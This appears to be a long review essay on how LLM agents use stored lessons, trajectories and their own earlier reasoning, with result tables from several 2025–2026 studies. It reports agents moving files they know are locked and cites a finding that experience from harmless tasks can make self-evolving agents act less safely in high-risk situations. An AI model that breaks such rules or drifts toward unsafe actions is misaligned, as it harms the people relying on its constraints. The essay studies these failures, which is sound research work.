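Another example raises doubts about the evaluator's verdicts. A user asked about the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent with lessons wrote that a stored item advised against opening an order's details when the total was visible. It reported $2,126.32 for an order from October 2022, and the evaluator marked this a failure. Without lessons, the agent reported $365.42 for a different order, and the evaluator marked this a success. But another of the paper's examples dates that order to May 2023, so it can't have been cancelled in 2022. If the error table is based on verdicts like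 this one, some of the failures it attributes to lessons may not be failures.

### How much the model draws on the lessons

The second proposed cause is that the model gives lessons little weight when it writes its output. To measure this, Zhao and colleagues used a technique they call integrated gradients. Language models use attention, a mechanism that determines how much each earlier word contributes as the model processes a later one. For each attention component $h$ in layer $l$, the formula is

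$$\text{IG}_{h,l} = A_{h,l}^{\top} \odot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}}\right|$$

$A$ is a table of attention weights. $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns its output a lower probability, and the fraction is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The symbol $\odot$ means the two tables are multiplied entry by entry. A word with an attention weight of 0.2 and a rate of 0.5 scores 0.1. If the rate is zero, the word scores zero, however much attention it gets. The researchers averaged these scores over the words in each part of the prompt.

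The name usually refers to a method that adds up such rates along a path from a blank input to the real one, but this formula does not add them up that way. To save memory, Zhao and colleagues also replaced the attention scores with an approximation based on how sensitive the loss is to each input word.

On ALFWorld with ExpeL, lessons had little influence in any layer, whether intact or altered. Stored trajectories had moderate influence, and the agent's current attempt had the most, especially in the later layers. The pattern held for Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. When the researchers emptied the lessons, the leftover heading received more weight in the early layers, but the increase then faded.

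These scores come from the prompt just before the agent's final action, which is late to look for a lesson's influence. Suppose a lesson recommends checking the fridge first, and the agent does so on its first move. By the last step, that visit is part of the current attempt, so the attempt will get the credit even though the lesson led to the visit. Scores from the first step would better test whether an agent uses its lessons to plan.

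### Tasks that need no memory

The third proposed cause is that models already know enough to do some tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested this with ExpeL on 100 questions each from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require several facts to answer. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers.

| What the researchers altered | 2Wiki, Qwen3-32B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-32B | 2Wiki, Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B |
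|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
| Trajectories: empty | 65 | 43 | 58 | 42 |
| Trajectories: shuffled | 63 | 46 | 55 | 42 |
| Trajectories: irrelevant | 63 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| Lessons: empty | 63 | 47 | 60 | 34 |
| Lessons: corrupted | 64 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Lessons: irrelevant | 65 | 45 | 59 | 40 |
| Lessons: filler | 64 | 45 | 56 | 44 |

No alteration has a consistent effect, and changes of a few points mean little with 100 questions. Trajectories mattered no more than lessons here, so agents do not always rely more on trajectories.

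Each row of the table alters one kind of record and leaves the other intact, and no row covers an agent with neither, so the table doesn't show that the models could manage without any experience. The two kinds may well be interchangeable. ExpeL derives its lessons from trajectories, so an agent that sees how an earlier question was answered may already have what the lesson would tell it. The models' own knowledge wasn't sufficient in any strong sense either, since they still got between 38% and 63% of the questions wrong with intact records. The stored experience may not have contained anything that would help with those.

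An agent may also understand a lesson but not need it. If the shopping agent already compares prices whenever a user wants the cheapest item, removing "Compare prices first" won't change its behaviour. The intervention measures whether the agent needed the lesson on that task, so unchanged behaviour doesn't show that the agent ignored it.

### The same score from different behaviour

Zhao and colleagues define reliance in terms of behaviour, but we can learn little about behaviour from an average success rate. Suppose a lesson helps an agent complete 10 of 100 tasks that it would otherwise have failed, but causes it to fail 10 others that it would have completed. Replacing the lesson with filler would leave the average unchanged, even though the lesson's content changed the outcome of 20 tasks.

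The paper's error table suggests that such opposing changes were common. Gemini's percentages are possible only if the lessons turned success into failure on at least 84 of the 584 tasks (31 shopping, 22 store management, 15 Reddit and 16 map). If the table and the averages come from the same runs, even more tasks must have gone from failure to success, because the lessons raised overall success. Some of these changes would happen on any rerun, and the counts compare lessons with no lessons rather than with filler. Comparing lessons with filler task by task, with repeated runs of each, would show how much of the change was due to the lessons' content.

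Behaviour can also change without affecting the outcome of any task. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) replaced the facts in an agent's digest with invented ones in the same format. In all 20 runs, the agent made between 3 and 23 more lookups than with the original facts. It made 18% more lookups than an agent with no digest, while the number of actions that carried out the task stayed the same. The researchers added this test after seeing their earlier results. They couldn't tell whether the agent was reacting to irrelevant facts or to contradictions among them, but in either case the content affected what it did.

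A success rate may also not show how safely an agent behaves. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that experience from harmless tasks alone could make agents less safe in high-risk situations. They attribute this to that experience's emphasis on getting things done.

Agents don't always look more attentive when judged by their actions. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) checked whether agents used a correct value that the software had retrieved for them. They acted on it in 30 of 55 cases, and better retrieval hardly changed this. Even agents with a clean transcript of everything ignored up to half the facts in tasks that required several.

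*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* uses a finer measure for agents that open the original runs behind their lessons. It codes whether a run supplied a new fact, filled in a detail that a lesson had left open, confirmed an existing plan or had no visible effect. An agent can be counted as using a run even if it then fails the task. The coding relies partly on the agent's stated reasons, so the doubts about trace faithfulness apply here too.

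### Better lessons at better times

If vague lessons are part of the problem, more specific ones should have more effect. Zhao and colleagues recommend lessons that fit the task and that an agent can act on. There is some evidence that condensed records can work well. *REM* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents, cites one study in which abstract procedures transferred to new tasks more reliably than detailed trajectories, and another in which well-chosen summaries helped coding agents but unfiltered context did not. The advantage of raw records in Zhao and colleagues' tests may therefore depend on which systems wrote the lessons.

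Software can also select memories by their measured effect, as *Memory as Belief* does. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise compares task performance with and without each memory. This is a sensible way to find useful memories, but it doesn't show whether a memory helps because of its content or because any added text would help. In ReasoningBank, rows of punctuation worked about as well as the lessons, so a meaningless entry could earn a high score.

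Agents may not consult their memory unless the software inserts notes into the prompt. In a small study, *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent had four relevant notes in its store, working tools for reading them and instructions to do so, but it made no memory calls in 114 turns. In another run, the software inserted notes into the prompt, and the agent looked up a stored note, deleted one that its work had made obsolete and saved a new one.

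*Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows up the ICML paper with ExpWeaver, a method that leaves the stored lessons unchanged but lets the agent request them while it reasons about its next step. The agent writes a marker, and the software retrieves records that match the current situation.

When models could choose whether to request stored lessons, some newer ones rarely did. GPT-5.2 made almost no requests for ReasoningBank's lessons on household chores, shopping or Wikipedia questions. Kimi-K2.5 averaged 1.14 requests per chore but almost none on the other tasks, while the older Qwen3-32B averaged 2.17 per chore. On chores, requests tended to come when the model was less certain about its next words. A strong model might make few requests because it doesn't need help or because it fails to recognise that it does.

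Zhao and colleagues tested whether the retrieved text mattered by letting agents request experience but returning nothing. In another version, they supplied experience at random steps, about as often as agents would have asked for it.

| Backbone and tasks, with ReasoningBank's lessons | Experience on request | Requests return nothing | Experience at random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, household chores | 73.4 | 71.6 | 68.5 |
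| Qwen3-32B, shopping | 59.7 | 54.6 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, household chores | 91.8 | 86.6 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, shopping | 53.3 | 50.9 | 48.3 |

In all 12 comparisons, which also covered Wikipedia questions and G-Memory, agents did best when they received experience on request. In 10 of the 12, agents given experience at random steps did worse than agents given empty replies. Lessons apparently can do harm when given at the wrong moment, which is hard to explain if agents disregard them.

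Individual score differences in these results need caution. With G-Memory, Qwen3-32B made only 0.04 requests per shopping task, so at most about 4% of the tasks included one. When those requests returned nothing, the average score fell from 45.6 to 39.5, which is more than so few tasks could account for. Some of the fall must have another cause, probably variation between runs.

Training may help agents decide when to consult their records. After reinforcement learning on household chores, Qwen3-4B scored 5.3 points higher with ExpWeaver than with lessons supplied once at the start, and 8.0 points higher than with lessons supplied at every step. The model might have learned to apply lessons more effectively, or to skip them when they would hinder it. Giving the trained agent fluent but wrong lessons would help distinguish these explanations.

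## Do earlier notes help or mislead the next decision?

Within a single task, an agent may reread reasoning it wrote a few steps earlier, while the evidence behind it is still in the prompt. The old text can save the agent from working everything out again, but it can mislead the agent if the situation has changed. Pedram Mouseli and Massieh Moayedi tested both possibilities in *Computation, Not Memory*, using a small artificial task in which software can check every action against the true state of the environment.

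### Moving files that may be locked

The agent manages three log files and a report by typing commands. It has to move every unlocked log into an archive, never touch a locked file, and finish with the report locked. The first message lists which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file. A message identifies the file but not whether it is now locked, so the agent must either work that out from the history or use one of its eight turns to check.

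In one episode, two locked logs, beta and gamma, were still waiting in the logs folder. The job switched gamma's lock, and the agent checked gamma, found it unlocked and moved it. The job then switched beta's lock, and the agent checked and moved beta. When the job switched beta again, the agent checked it, found it locked and ended the episode. The agent could have skipped the checks, because a locked file must be unlocked after one switch.

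Mouseli and Moayedi count an attempt whenever the agent tries to move or delete a file that is still in the logs folder. The violation rate is

$$V = \frac{\text{attempts on locked files}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

In the episode above, the agent made two attempts, both on unlocked files, so its rate was zero. If it had also tried to move beta at the start, the rate would have been one in three.

The researchers varied whether the agent reasoned before each command and how much of its earlier text stayed in the prompt. They kept all the messages and commands in every version, so the agent always had enough evidence to work out the locks. They then calculated two effects:

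$$\Delta_{\text{gen}} = V(\text{no reasoning, none kept}) - V(\text{reasoning, none kept})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{ret}} = V(\text{reasoning, none kept}) - V(\text{reasoning, all kept})$$

The benefit of generating reasoning now is separate from the extra benefit of keeping what the agent wrote before. The models' chat templates remove earlier reasoning by default, so the researchers wrote it back into the prompt as ordinary text.

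| Reasoning before each command | Earlier text in the prompt | Violation rate, Qwen3-8B | Violation rate, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands only | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Yes | Commands only | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Commands and short replies | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Yes | Commands, replies and full reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% |

For Qwen3-8B, generating reasoning cut violations by 20.9 percentage points, while retaining it cut them by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, generating reasoning cut violations by 10.4 points and retaining it cut them by 1.4.

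Keeping earlier reasoning has one benefit that the violation rate doesn't measure. With its earlier reasoning in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B completed the whole task in 65% of episodes, compared with 53% without it, mostly because it more often left the report locked at the end. Qwen3-8B completed the task in 76% of episodes either way.

### What fresh reasoning contributes

Qwen3-8B usually broke the rule even though it could tell that the file was locked. Of its 112 violations on log files without reasoning, 106 involved a file whose latest recorded setting was "locked" and whose lock had not switched since, so the model had no change to track. When the researchers asked about such files directly, it nearly always answered correctly.

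A further experiment used 400 saved decision points for each model and varied the text just before the command. The table gives violations out of attempts.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| As many dots as the model's own reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 | 10 of 25 |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
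| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

The dots didn't help, unlike the punctuation in ReasoningBank, which replaced only the stored lessons and left the agent free to reason before acting.

The correct table lowered the violation rate per attempt, but it also led Qwen3-8B to check files much less (18 times instead of 155) and to issue nearly twice as many move commands. The model committed more violations in total than when it had no table. At least for small models that act without reasoning, accurate facts in memory do not ensure safe actions.

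### When keeping the notes helps

An agent that doesn't reason before acting can still benefit from reasoning it wrote earlier. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 decisions per model from episodes in which the agent had been reasoning, and had the model choose the next command without reasoning. With only past commands in the prompt, Qwen3-8B made 5.25 violations per 100 decisions and Qwen3.5-9B made 9.75. With the full earlier reasoning, both made 1.25.

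Nearly all of this benefit came from the short replies that the agents had written after their reasoning, which often included a sentence or two about the situation. Keeping only these replies reduced violations to 1.5 and 1.0 per 100 decisions. Qwen3.5-9B improved partly because it did less, moving 24 unlocked logs when it had its full earlier reasoning, 40 when it had only the commands, and 67 when it had only the commands but reasoned afresh.

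The researchers also tested which sentences in the notes mattered. For Qwen3.5-9B, sentences that only gave a lock setting reduced violations to 6.0 per 100 decisions, hardly better than the 6.5 when the researchers replaced every note with repetitions of "Noted." Sentences that combined a lock setting with an action, such as a plan to move the file, reduced them to 2.0. The pattern was similar but weaker for Qwen3-8B. This fits the result for the correct table, since these models seem to need both the fact and help acting on it.

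Keeping earlier reasoning also helped in longer episodes, even when the agent reasoned at every step. With sixteen turns and seven lock switches, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 4.6% with past commands only and 1.7% with its full earlier reasoning. Short replies alone made no difference here (4.8%). There were few violations (25 in 547 attempts with commands only and 9 in 518 with full reasoning), so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

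An agent also writes less reasoning when its prompt includes its earlier reasoning. In the eight-turn episodes, Qwen3-8B wrote about 3,600 characters of reasoning per turn with the earlier reasoning and about 8,300 without it, presumably because it reused some of its earlier work. The violation rate was about the same in both cases.

Old reasoning can also help by serving as an example. When Qwen3-8B received the task as plain text instead of in its chat format, keeping earlier reasoning in its history reduced violations from 17.7% to 7.6%. But the model wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning in 87% of turns when its history contained only commands, compared with 13% when it could see its earlier reasoning. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from the model continuing to reason, not from anything it remembered.

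### When a note goes out of date

A note can become wrong when the situation changes. To test how this affects the agent, Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 points per model at which it had correctly noted that a log file was unlocked. They then had it choose its next command under two versions of the prompt. In one, nothing had changed. The other added a message that the file's lock had been switched, so the file was now locked and the note was out of date. The table shows how many times out of 75 the agent tried to move or delete the file.

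| Fresh reasoning | Earlier notes | Qwen3-8B, still unlocked | Qwen3-8B, newly locked | Qwen3.5-9B, still unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, newly locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | 10 | 32 | 20 |
| No | Yes | 36 | 31 | 33 | 17 |
| Yes | No | 36 | 19 | 46 | 13 |
| Yes | Yes | 52 | 21 | 40 | 1 |

When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, the notes raised its unsafe moves from 10 to 31. It moved the file almost as often after the switch as before, so it was acting on the note, and the new message had little effect. The notes did not increase unsafe moves by Qwen3.5-9B, which made 20 without them and 17 with them.

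Fresh reasoning made both models respond to the switch, but the number of unsafe moves alone doesn't show this well. Qwen3-8B made 21 unsafe moves with notes and reasoning, twice as many as with neither, but with neither it rarely moved the file even when that was safe. The researchers therefore subtracted the agent's rate of moving the file when it was locked from its rate when it was unlocked. An agent that always moved the unlocked file and never moved the locked one would score 1. With notes, Qwen3-8B scored (36 − 31)/75, or 0.07, without reasoning and (52 − 21)/75, or 0.41, with it.

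The opposite test used notes that a file was locked. While such a note was correct, it helped the agent. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move the locked file 3 times with its notes and 19 times without them. After a switch had unlocked the file, the same kind of note hindered the agent. Qwen3.5-9B, with notes but no fresh reasoning, never moved the file. Averaged over both tests, fresh reasoning raised the score with notes from 0.07 to 0.33 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.11 to 0.31 for Qwen3.5-9B, still well short of 1.

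In all 21 cases where Qwen3-8B reasoned and still moved the newly locked file, the job had switched that file's lock earlier in the episode. In 11 of them, the model wrote that the lock had switched "again" but concluded that the file was unlocked. It seemed to confuse the new event with the old one. In a rerun with each message labelled by its position, such as "Event after command 4", unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13 of 75. The count without labels differed from the earlier one because the model's long reasoning varied between runs. The labels did not clearly help the agent when it acted without reasoning.

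An outdated value can mislead a model even if it isn't in the agent's own notes. Qwen3-8B was asked directly whether particular files were locked, and its answers were scored by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. Without reasoning, it scored 0.99 when the last setting in the prompt was still current. When a switch had made that setting wrong, it scored 0.28, so it tended to give the outdated answer. When it reasoned before answering, that score rose to 0.77.

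In the outdated-note test, the researchers had added most of the announcements to saved episodes. Of the 150 cases for each model, 23 for Qwen3-8B and 41 for Qwen3.5-9B came from the agents' own episodes.

### Reasoning written for a different history

Fresh reasoning protects an agent from an outdated note only if it reaches the right conclusion, because the agent tends to do what the reasoning concludes. The swap test shows how strong this tendency is. It uses two prompts that differ only in whether the opening message lists beta as locked or unlocked, and neither prompt mentions beta's lock again. The model reasons about each prompt separately. The researchers then swap the two pieces of reasoning, and the model chooses a command.

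Neither model moved the locked file when given its own reasoning. When given reasoning written for the prompt in which the file was unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, even though the opening message listed it as locked. They moved the file about as often when it was unlocked (45 and 41 pairs). When the reasoning stayed the same, changing the history changed whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs.

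The result held for Qwen3-8B when the job had switched the file's lock once, so that the model had to work out the current setting. It moved the locked file in 4 of 122 pairs with its own reasoning and in 39 with the swapped reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B moved it in 7 of 303 pairs with its own reasoning and in 12 with the swapped reasoning. But in these cases Qwen3.5-9B seldom moved even an unlocked file with its own reasoning, so a swap could not have changed much.

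In a smaller edit, Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the explicit statements of the file's lock, for example from "locked" to "unlocked". This changed whether the model moved the file in only one pair. One edited trace for Qwen3.5-9B listed alpha as unlocked but still contained the conclusion not to touch alpha, and the model left the file alone. The action apparently depends more on the plan at the end of the reasoning than on the facts listed along the way.

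The swapped text replaced the agent's current reasoning, so this doesn't test how far agents trust stored notes. It does show that the reasoning affected the action, since the action changed with it. But as the hint tests showed, reasoning that affects an action can still leave out other influences.

### Larger models and more realistic tasks

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B are small open-weight models from one developer, and real work rarely resembles the lock task. Mouseli and Moayedi found that generating reasoning reduced violations in Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but they tested retention only on these two models and an untuned version of Qwen3-8B. They also kept the whole history in the prompt, and retained reasoning may matter more when software has removed or summarised earlier observations.

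Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison on other models in *Think or Remember*. They started agents on a task, then continued each run twice, with and without all the earlier reasoning in the prompt. The agents reasoned at every step in both versions, so the difference corresponds to the retention effect. On HotpotQA's Wikipedia questions, dropping earlier reasoning lowered the share of fully correct answers by 9 to 23 percentage points across the four models tested, a much larger effect than in the eight-turn lock task.

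On ScienceWorld's simulated science experiments, four Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters solved about as many tasks with their earlier reasoning as without it. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b solved 3 of 88 tasks with its earlier reasoning and 20 without it. But its official chat template leaves out reasoning from completed turns, so Wisznia and colleagues had to build a custom format to include it. The unfamiliar format may have caused some of the failures.

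Removing earlier reasoning changed the agents' behaviour even where it didn't affect their success. For three of the four Qwen3 models on ScienceWorld, runs without it used 1.7 to 1.9 times as much computation, on a server that reuses earlier calculations. Most of the increase came from what the agents did differently, such as restating a plan they could no longer see. In another test, the researchers replaced the earlier reasoning with passages of similar length from a pool of other runs. Median computation rose to about 2.6 times the original for the 4-billion-parameter model and 5.2 times for the 8-billion one, so the content of the old reasoning affected what these agents did next.

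Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, tested a considerably stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on office, coding, security and web tasks. Deleting all earlier reasoning raised its average score on 80 tasks from 62.7 to 71.8. This does not establish that the old reasoning had been misleading the agent, because deleting a random 5% of it also raised the score, by 5.3 points, and so small a deletion is unlikely to have removed many bad conclusions. The gains came mainly from the security and web tasks, while the coding score stayed the same. Some of the improvement may be variation between runs.

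Wang and colleagues' smaller controlled tests show more clearly when old reasoning matters. With only its latest reasoning in the prompt, the agent scored 0.872 on a set of rules for judging its next step, the same as with its full history. Deleting just the latest reasoning lowered the score to 0.760, and deleting all of it lowered it to 0.675. But once the agent had written the relevant code to disk, clearing its reasoning made no difference. They conclude that old reasoning is most valuable while it is the agent's only record of a plan or conclusion.

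This could explain some of the disagreement between the studies. In the lock task, a few lines of history are enough to work out every setting again, so an agent that reasons loses little without its notes. A HotpotQA agent has to combine facts from several long paragraphs, and its conclusions about which ones matter may exist only in its reasoning. Wisznia and colleagues did not test this explanation.

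### Keeping reasoning between tool calls

Model developers and researchers who train tool-using agents mostly report that retaining an agent's reasoning from one tool call to the next helps. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found gains of about 2–5% for Qwen3 reasoning models on a multi-turn tool-calling benchmark. In *DeepTool* (2026), retaining the reasoning improved results on all seven benchmarks. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, describes consistent gains, the largest in software engineering and multi-step search.

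DeepTool and MiniMax-M2 were designed to carry their reasoning forward, so removing it may hurt them partly because the prompt no longer resembles what they saw in training. The extra reasoning may have hurt gpt-oss-20b for the same reason. These comparisons show which setting suits a given model, but they can't separate the value of the notes from the effect of a familiar format.

The benefit doesn't clearly extend to conversation. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash in four kinds of dialogue. Keeping earlier reasoning lowered the model's average results in social role-play, emotional support and persuading people to donate, but raised its average in bargaining from 0.51 to 0.57. Old reasoning might go out of date faster in conversation than in a coding task because a partner's mood or position can shift with every message,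 but the study did not test this.

In March 2026, Anthropic began clearing Claude's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. This was meant to happen once per session, but a bug repeated it on every later turn, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive" until Anthropic fixed it in April. Other changes were affecting the models around the same time, so users' complaints don't show how much the missing reasoning mattered.

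OpenAI has since moved towards keeping more reasoning. By default, GPT-5.6 can draw on reasoning from all turns, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*. The guide recommends this setting when a task's goals, assumptions and priorities stay stable, and using only the current turn's reasoning when earlier reasoning is no longer relevant. A developer can often tell in advance whether the goals will stay the same, but it is harder to foresee an event like the lock switch, where one message makes an earlier conclusion false even though the goal hasn't changed.

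## How do mistakes in stored reasoning return in later tasks?

A mistake in a memory store can mislead an agent in any later task for which the software retrieves that record, whereas an outdated note about a locked file can mislead it only until the task ends. If the agent repeats the mistake, the software may also save the new attempt, and a model may later write a lesson from both. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied how agents copy their records by running three agents through long series of tasks.

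### Agents that follow similar records

The first agent, EHRAgent, answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records by writing code that searches them. Before each of 2,392 questions, it read four similar earlier questions and the code it had stored for them. AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and it read one earlier case before each of its 2,000 cases. The CIC-IoT Agent uses measurements of network traffic to assign the traffic to one of 34 categories, nearly all of them types of attack. It read three earlier cases before each of its 1,200 cases. Only the CIC-IoT Agent stored written reasoning with its output, so the study is mostly about copied actions. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model.

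Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the retrieved output, a pattern they call experience-following. For EHRAgent, they compared questions by the cosine similarity of their embeddings and code with a tool for detecting plagiarised programs.

The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying. Similar questions need similar code, so even an agent that never read its records would show some of this correlation. The researchers also plotted running averages, which can rise together simply because a growing store offers closer matches. For AgentDriver, the main text describes output similarity as a comparison with the retrieved record, but the appendix defines it as closeness to the correct path, which would measure accuracy rather than copying.

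Xiong and colleagues got better evidence by changing the records. In one test, they replaced AgentDriver's stored paths with the correct ones while it retrieved the same cases as before. The agent immediately did better, so its output depended on what the records contained. In another test, they added random errors to its initial records, and its performance dropped rapidly within 500 cases even though the agent stored nothing new. Both results fit the earlier finding that agents react more to altered trajectories than to altered lessons.

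### Four rules for what to store

Each agent started with 100 or 180 records, and the researchers compared four rules for adding more. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

| What the software added | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Every attempt | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Attempts that a model approved | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
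| Attempts that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Storing everything made EHRAgent and AgentDriver worse than storing nothing new. For the CIC-IoT Agent, results under the first three rules differed by less than a point on 1,200 cases, which could easily be due to chance.

Xiong and colleagues describe the last rule as a substitute for human review, but their software compared each attempt with the correct answer, which an agent in ordinary use doesn't have. The 38.86% therefore shows how much a nearly perfect filter could help. Developers have only fallible judges, such as the one in ReasoningBank, and may not get the same benefit.

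The rule that relied on a model's approval is closer to normal use. It lowered AgentDriver's success rate by 3.5 points compared with adding nothing, but nearly doubled EHRAgent's. EHRAgent had no separate judge, and the software stored an attempt if the agent itself had signalled that the task was complete.

The filter was very loose. It added 1,781 records, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than 1,000 of the new records must have been wrong. Yet the agent did more than twice as well as when the software stored everything, even though that store had only 530 more records. Bad records may therefore not all do the same amount of damage. Unfinished attempts may be especially harmful, since an agent that imitates one may not finish either.

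### How an error spreads

Suppose a clinician asks EHRAgent how many patients had diabetes. The agent's code counts hospital stays instead of patients, so it counts someone with three stays three times. The software stores the code. When another clinician asks about asthma, the agent retrieves that code, changes the diagnosis and counts stays again. The software stores the new code too, so when someone asks about pneumonia, the agent may retrieve two examples with the same mistake.

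Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. They measured it with AgentDriver by comparing each ordinary store with one in which correct paths had replaced the agent's own. The performance gap grew during the run when the software added every attempt, or every attempt that the model approved. The gap could have grown because errors worsen with each copy, or because the agent found closer matches, which it follows more strictly. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

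With the strict filter, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 cases the agent did slightly better with its own successful paths than with the correct ones. This is surprising, but a model may more easily adapt paths like those it already produces.

### Deleting records with a poor history

Even a record of a correct answer can be a bad example. A filter that checks only the outcome would keep the record of the shopping agent buying the top cable, and an agent that copied it on a page that listed the cables in a different order would buy the wrong one. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the study, uses the term "misaligned experience replay" for attempts that seem correct but are of little use as examples or even misleading. The earlier version used the term for records whose tasks looked similar to the new one but whose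 outputs the agent didn't follow closely.

Such records are hard to recognise when the software stores them, but later tasks provide evidence. The researchers' deletion rule waits until the software has retrieved a record several times, then looks at how well the agent did on those occasions. After $k$ retrievals, the software deletes the record if

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\Phi(q_m, e_m) \le \beta$$

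Here $q_m$ is the $m$-th task for which the agent read the record, $e_m$ is what the agent did, and $\Phi$ is the evaluator's score. For EHRAgent with the strict evaluator, the score was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the threshold $\beta$ was 0.7. If the agent read a record before six questions and answered four of them correctly, the record's average score is 0.67, which is below the threshold, so the software deletes it.

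| Evaluator and rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, no deletion | 38.89% | 50.94% | 63.33% |
| Correct answers, deletion by history | 42.65% | 51.81% | 67.67% |
| Model's approval, no deletion | 31.35% | 37.04% | 60.67% |
| Model's approval, deletion by history | 32.04% | 34.02% | 53.08% |

Deletion helped all three agents when the evaluation used correct answers. When a model was the evaluator, deletion lowered the CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy by 7.6 points, presumably because the model's misjudgements led the software to delete good records. The conference version calls later evaluations "free quality labels" for stored memories. These labels require no extra work if something already checks each task reliably, but reliable checking is much of the difficulty.

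The average is also a crude measure of which records cause wrong answers. EHRAgent read four records before each question, and a wrong answer counted against all four, including any that had helped. The reruns in *Memory as Belief* avoid this problem.

A second rule deletes records that the software has rarely retrieved recently, such as those that EHRAgent hadn't retrieved in the last 200 questions. With both rules and the strict evaluator, EHRAgent answered 42.88% of the questions correctly and kept 248 records, compared with the 1,012 it kept without deletion. The paper's formula for combining the rules would delete a record only if it met both conditions. But using both rules left fewer records than using either rule alone, so the software must have deleted records that met either condition.

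### How a deleted rule can come back

Mistakes can return in another way when the store also contains lessons. *More Memory, Worse Agents* distinguishes error propagation, in which an agent reuses a faulty record, from error reproduction, in which a model writes the fault into a new lesson. Reproduction can happen even after someone deletes the original lesson.

Suppose the shopping agent has the rule "Sort by price and buy the first item" in its memory store. One user asks for AA batteries, and another asks for a case for a particular phone. The agent follows the rule both times, and the cheapest case happens to fit. The software saves both trajectories as successes. Then a third user receives a laptop charger that doesn't fit. The developer traces the purchase to the rule and deletes the rule.

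The next time a model writes lessons, its prompt no longer contains the deleted rule, but it still contains the trajectories for the batteries and the phone case. In both, the agent sorted by price, bought the first item and succeeded. The model writes, "For accessories, sort by price and take the first result." This new rule also omits any check that the product fits, so the agent may buy the wrong laptop charger again. To prevent this, the developer would have to find the trajectories that the old rule influenced, which is practical only if the software logged which rules were in the prompt for each task.

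The paper breaks the process into three probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{a faulty rule is reproduced and stored}) = q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the model writing a new rule reads at least one trajectory produced with a faulty rule in the prompt. If it does, $\alpha$ is the chance that the new rule is also faulty, and $\eta$ is the chance that the software then stores it. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the chance that all three happen is their product, 0.18. Deleting the old rule leaves $q$ unchanged at first, because the trajectories remain. Excluding those trajectories would reduce $q$ to zero, and a good filter on new rules would reduce $\eta$.

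The formula doesn't predict that errors will multiply. A model might write the same faulty rule even if the agent had never seen the old one, since agents can easily fall into the habit of buying the first item. Finding out whether the old rule made a difference would require comparing $\alpha$ with the rate of faulty rules written from unaffected trajectories.

### The evidence for reproduction

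*More Memory, Worse Agents* reports such a comparison, but it shows only an association. The researchers flagged a stored rule as harmful if agents with it in their prompts succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than agents without it. They then traced each new rule to the trajectories it came from, and to the older rules in the prompt when the agent produced those trajectories. In most of the six settings they examined, new rules were more likely to be flagged if at least one of these older rules was flagged. The largest gap was 55 points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

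Task difficulty could produce the same pattern. If chores that involve heating food are unusually hard, the software will flag rules about heating even if the advice is good, because those rules appear in the prompts for hard tasks. New rules based on those chores will also be about heating, so the software may flag them too. The flags depend only on success rates, and nobody checked whether the new rules repeated the specific faults of the old ones. The paper gives no group sizes for this comparison and doesn't claim that one rule caused the other.

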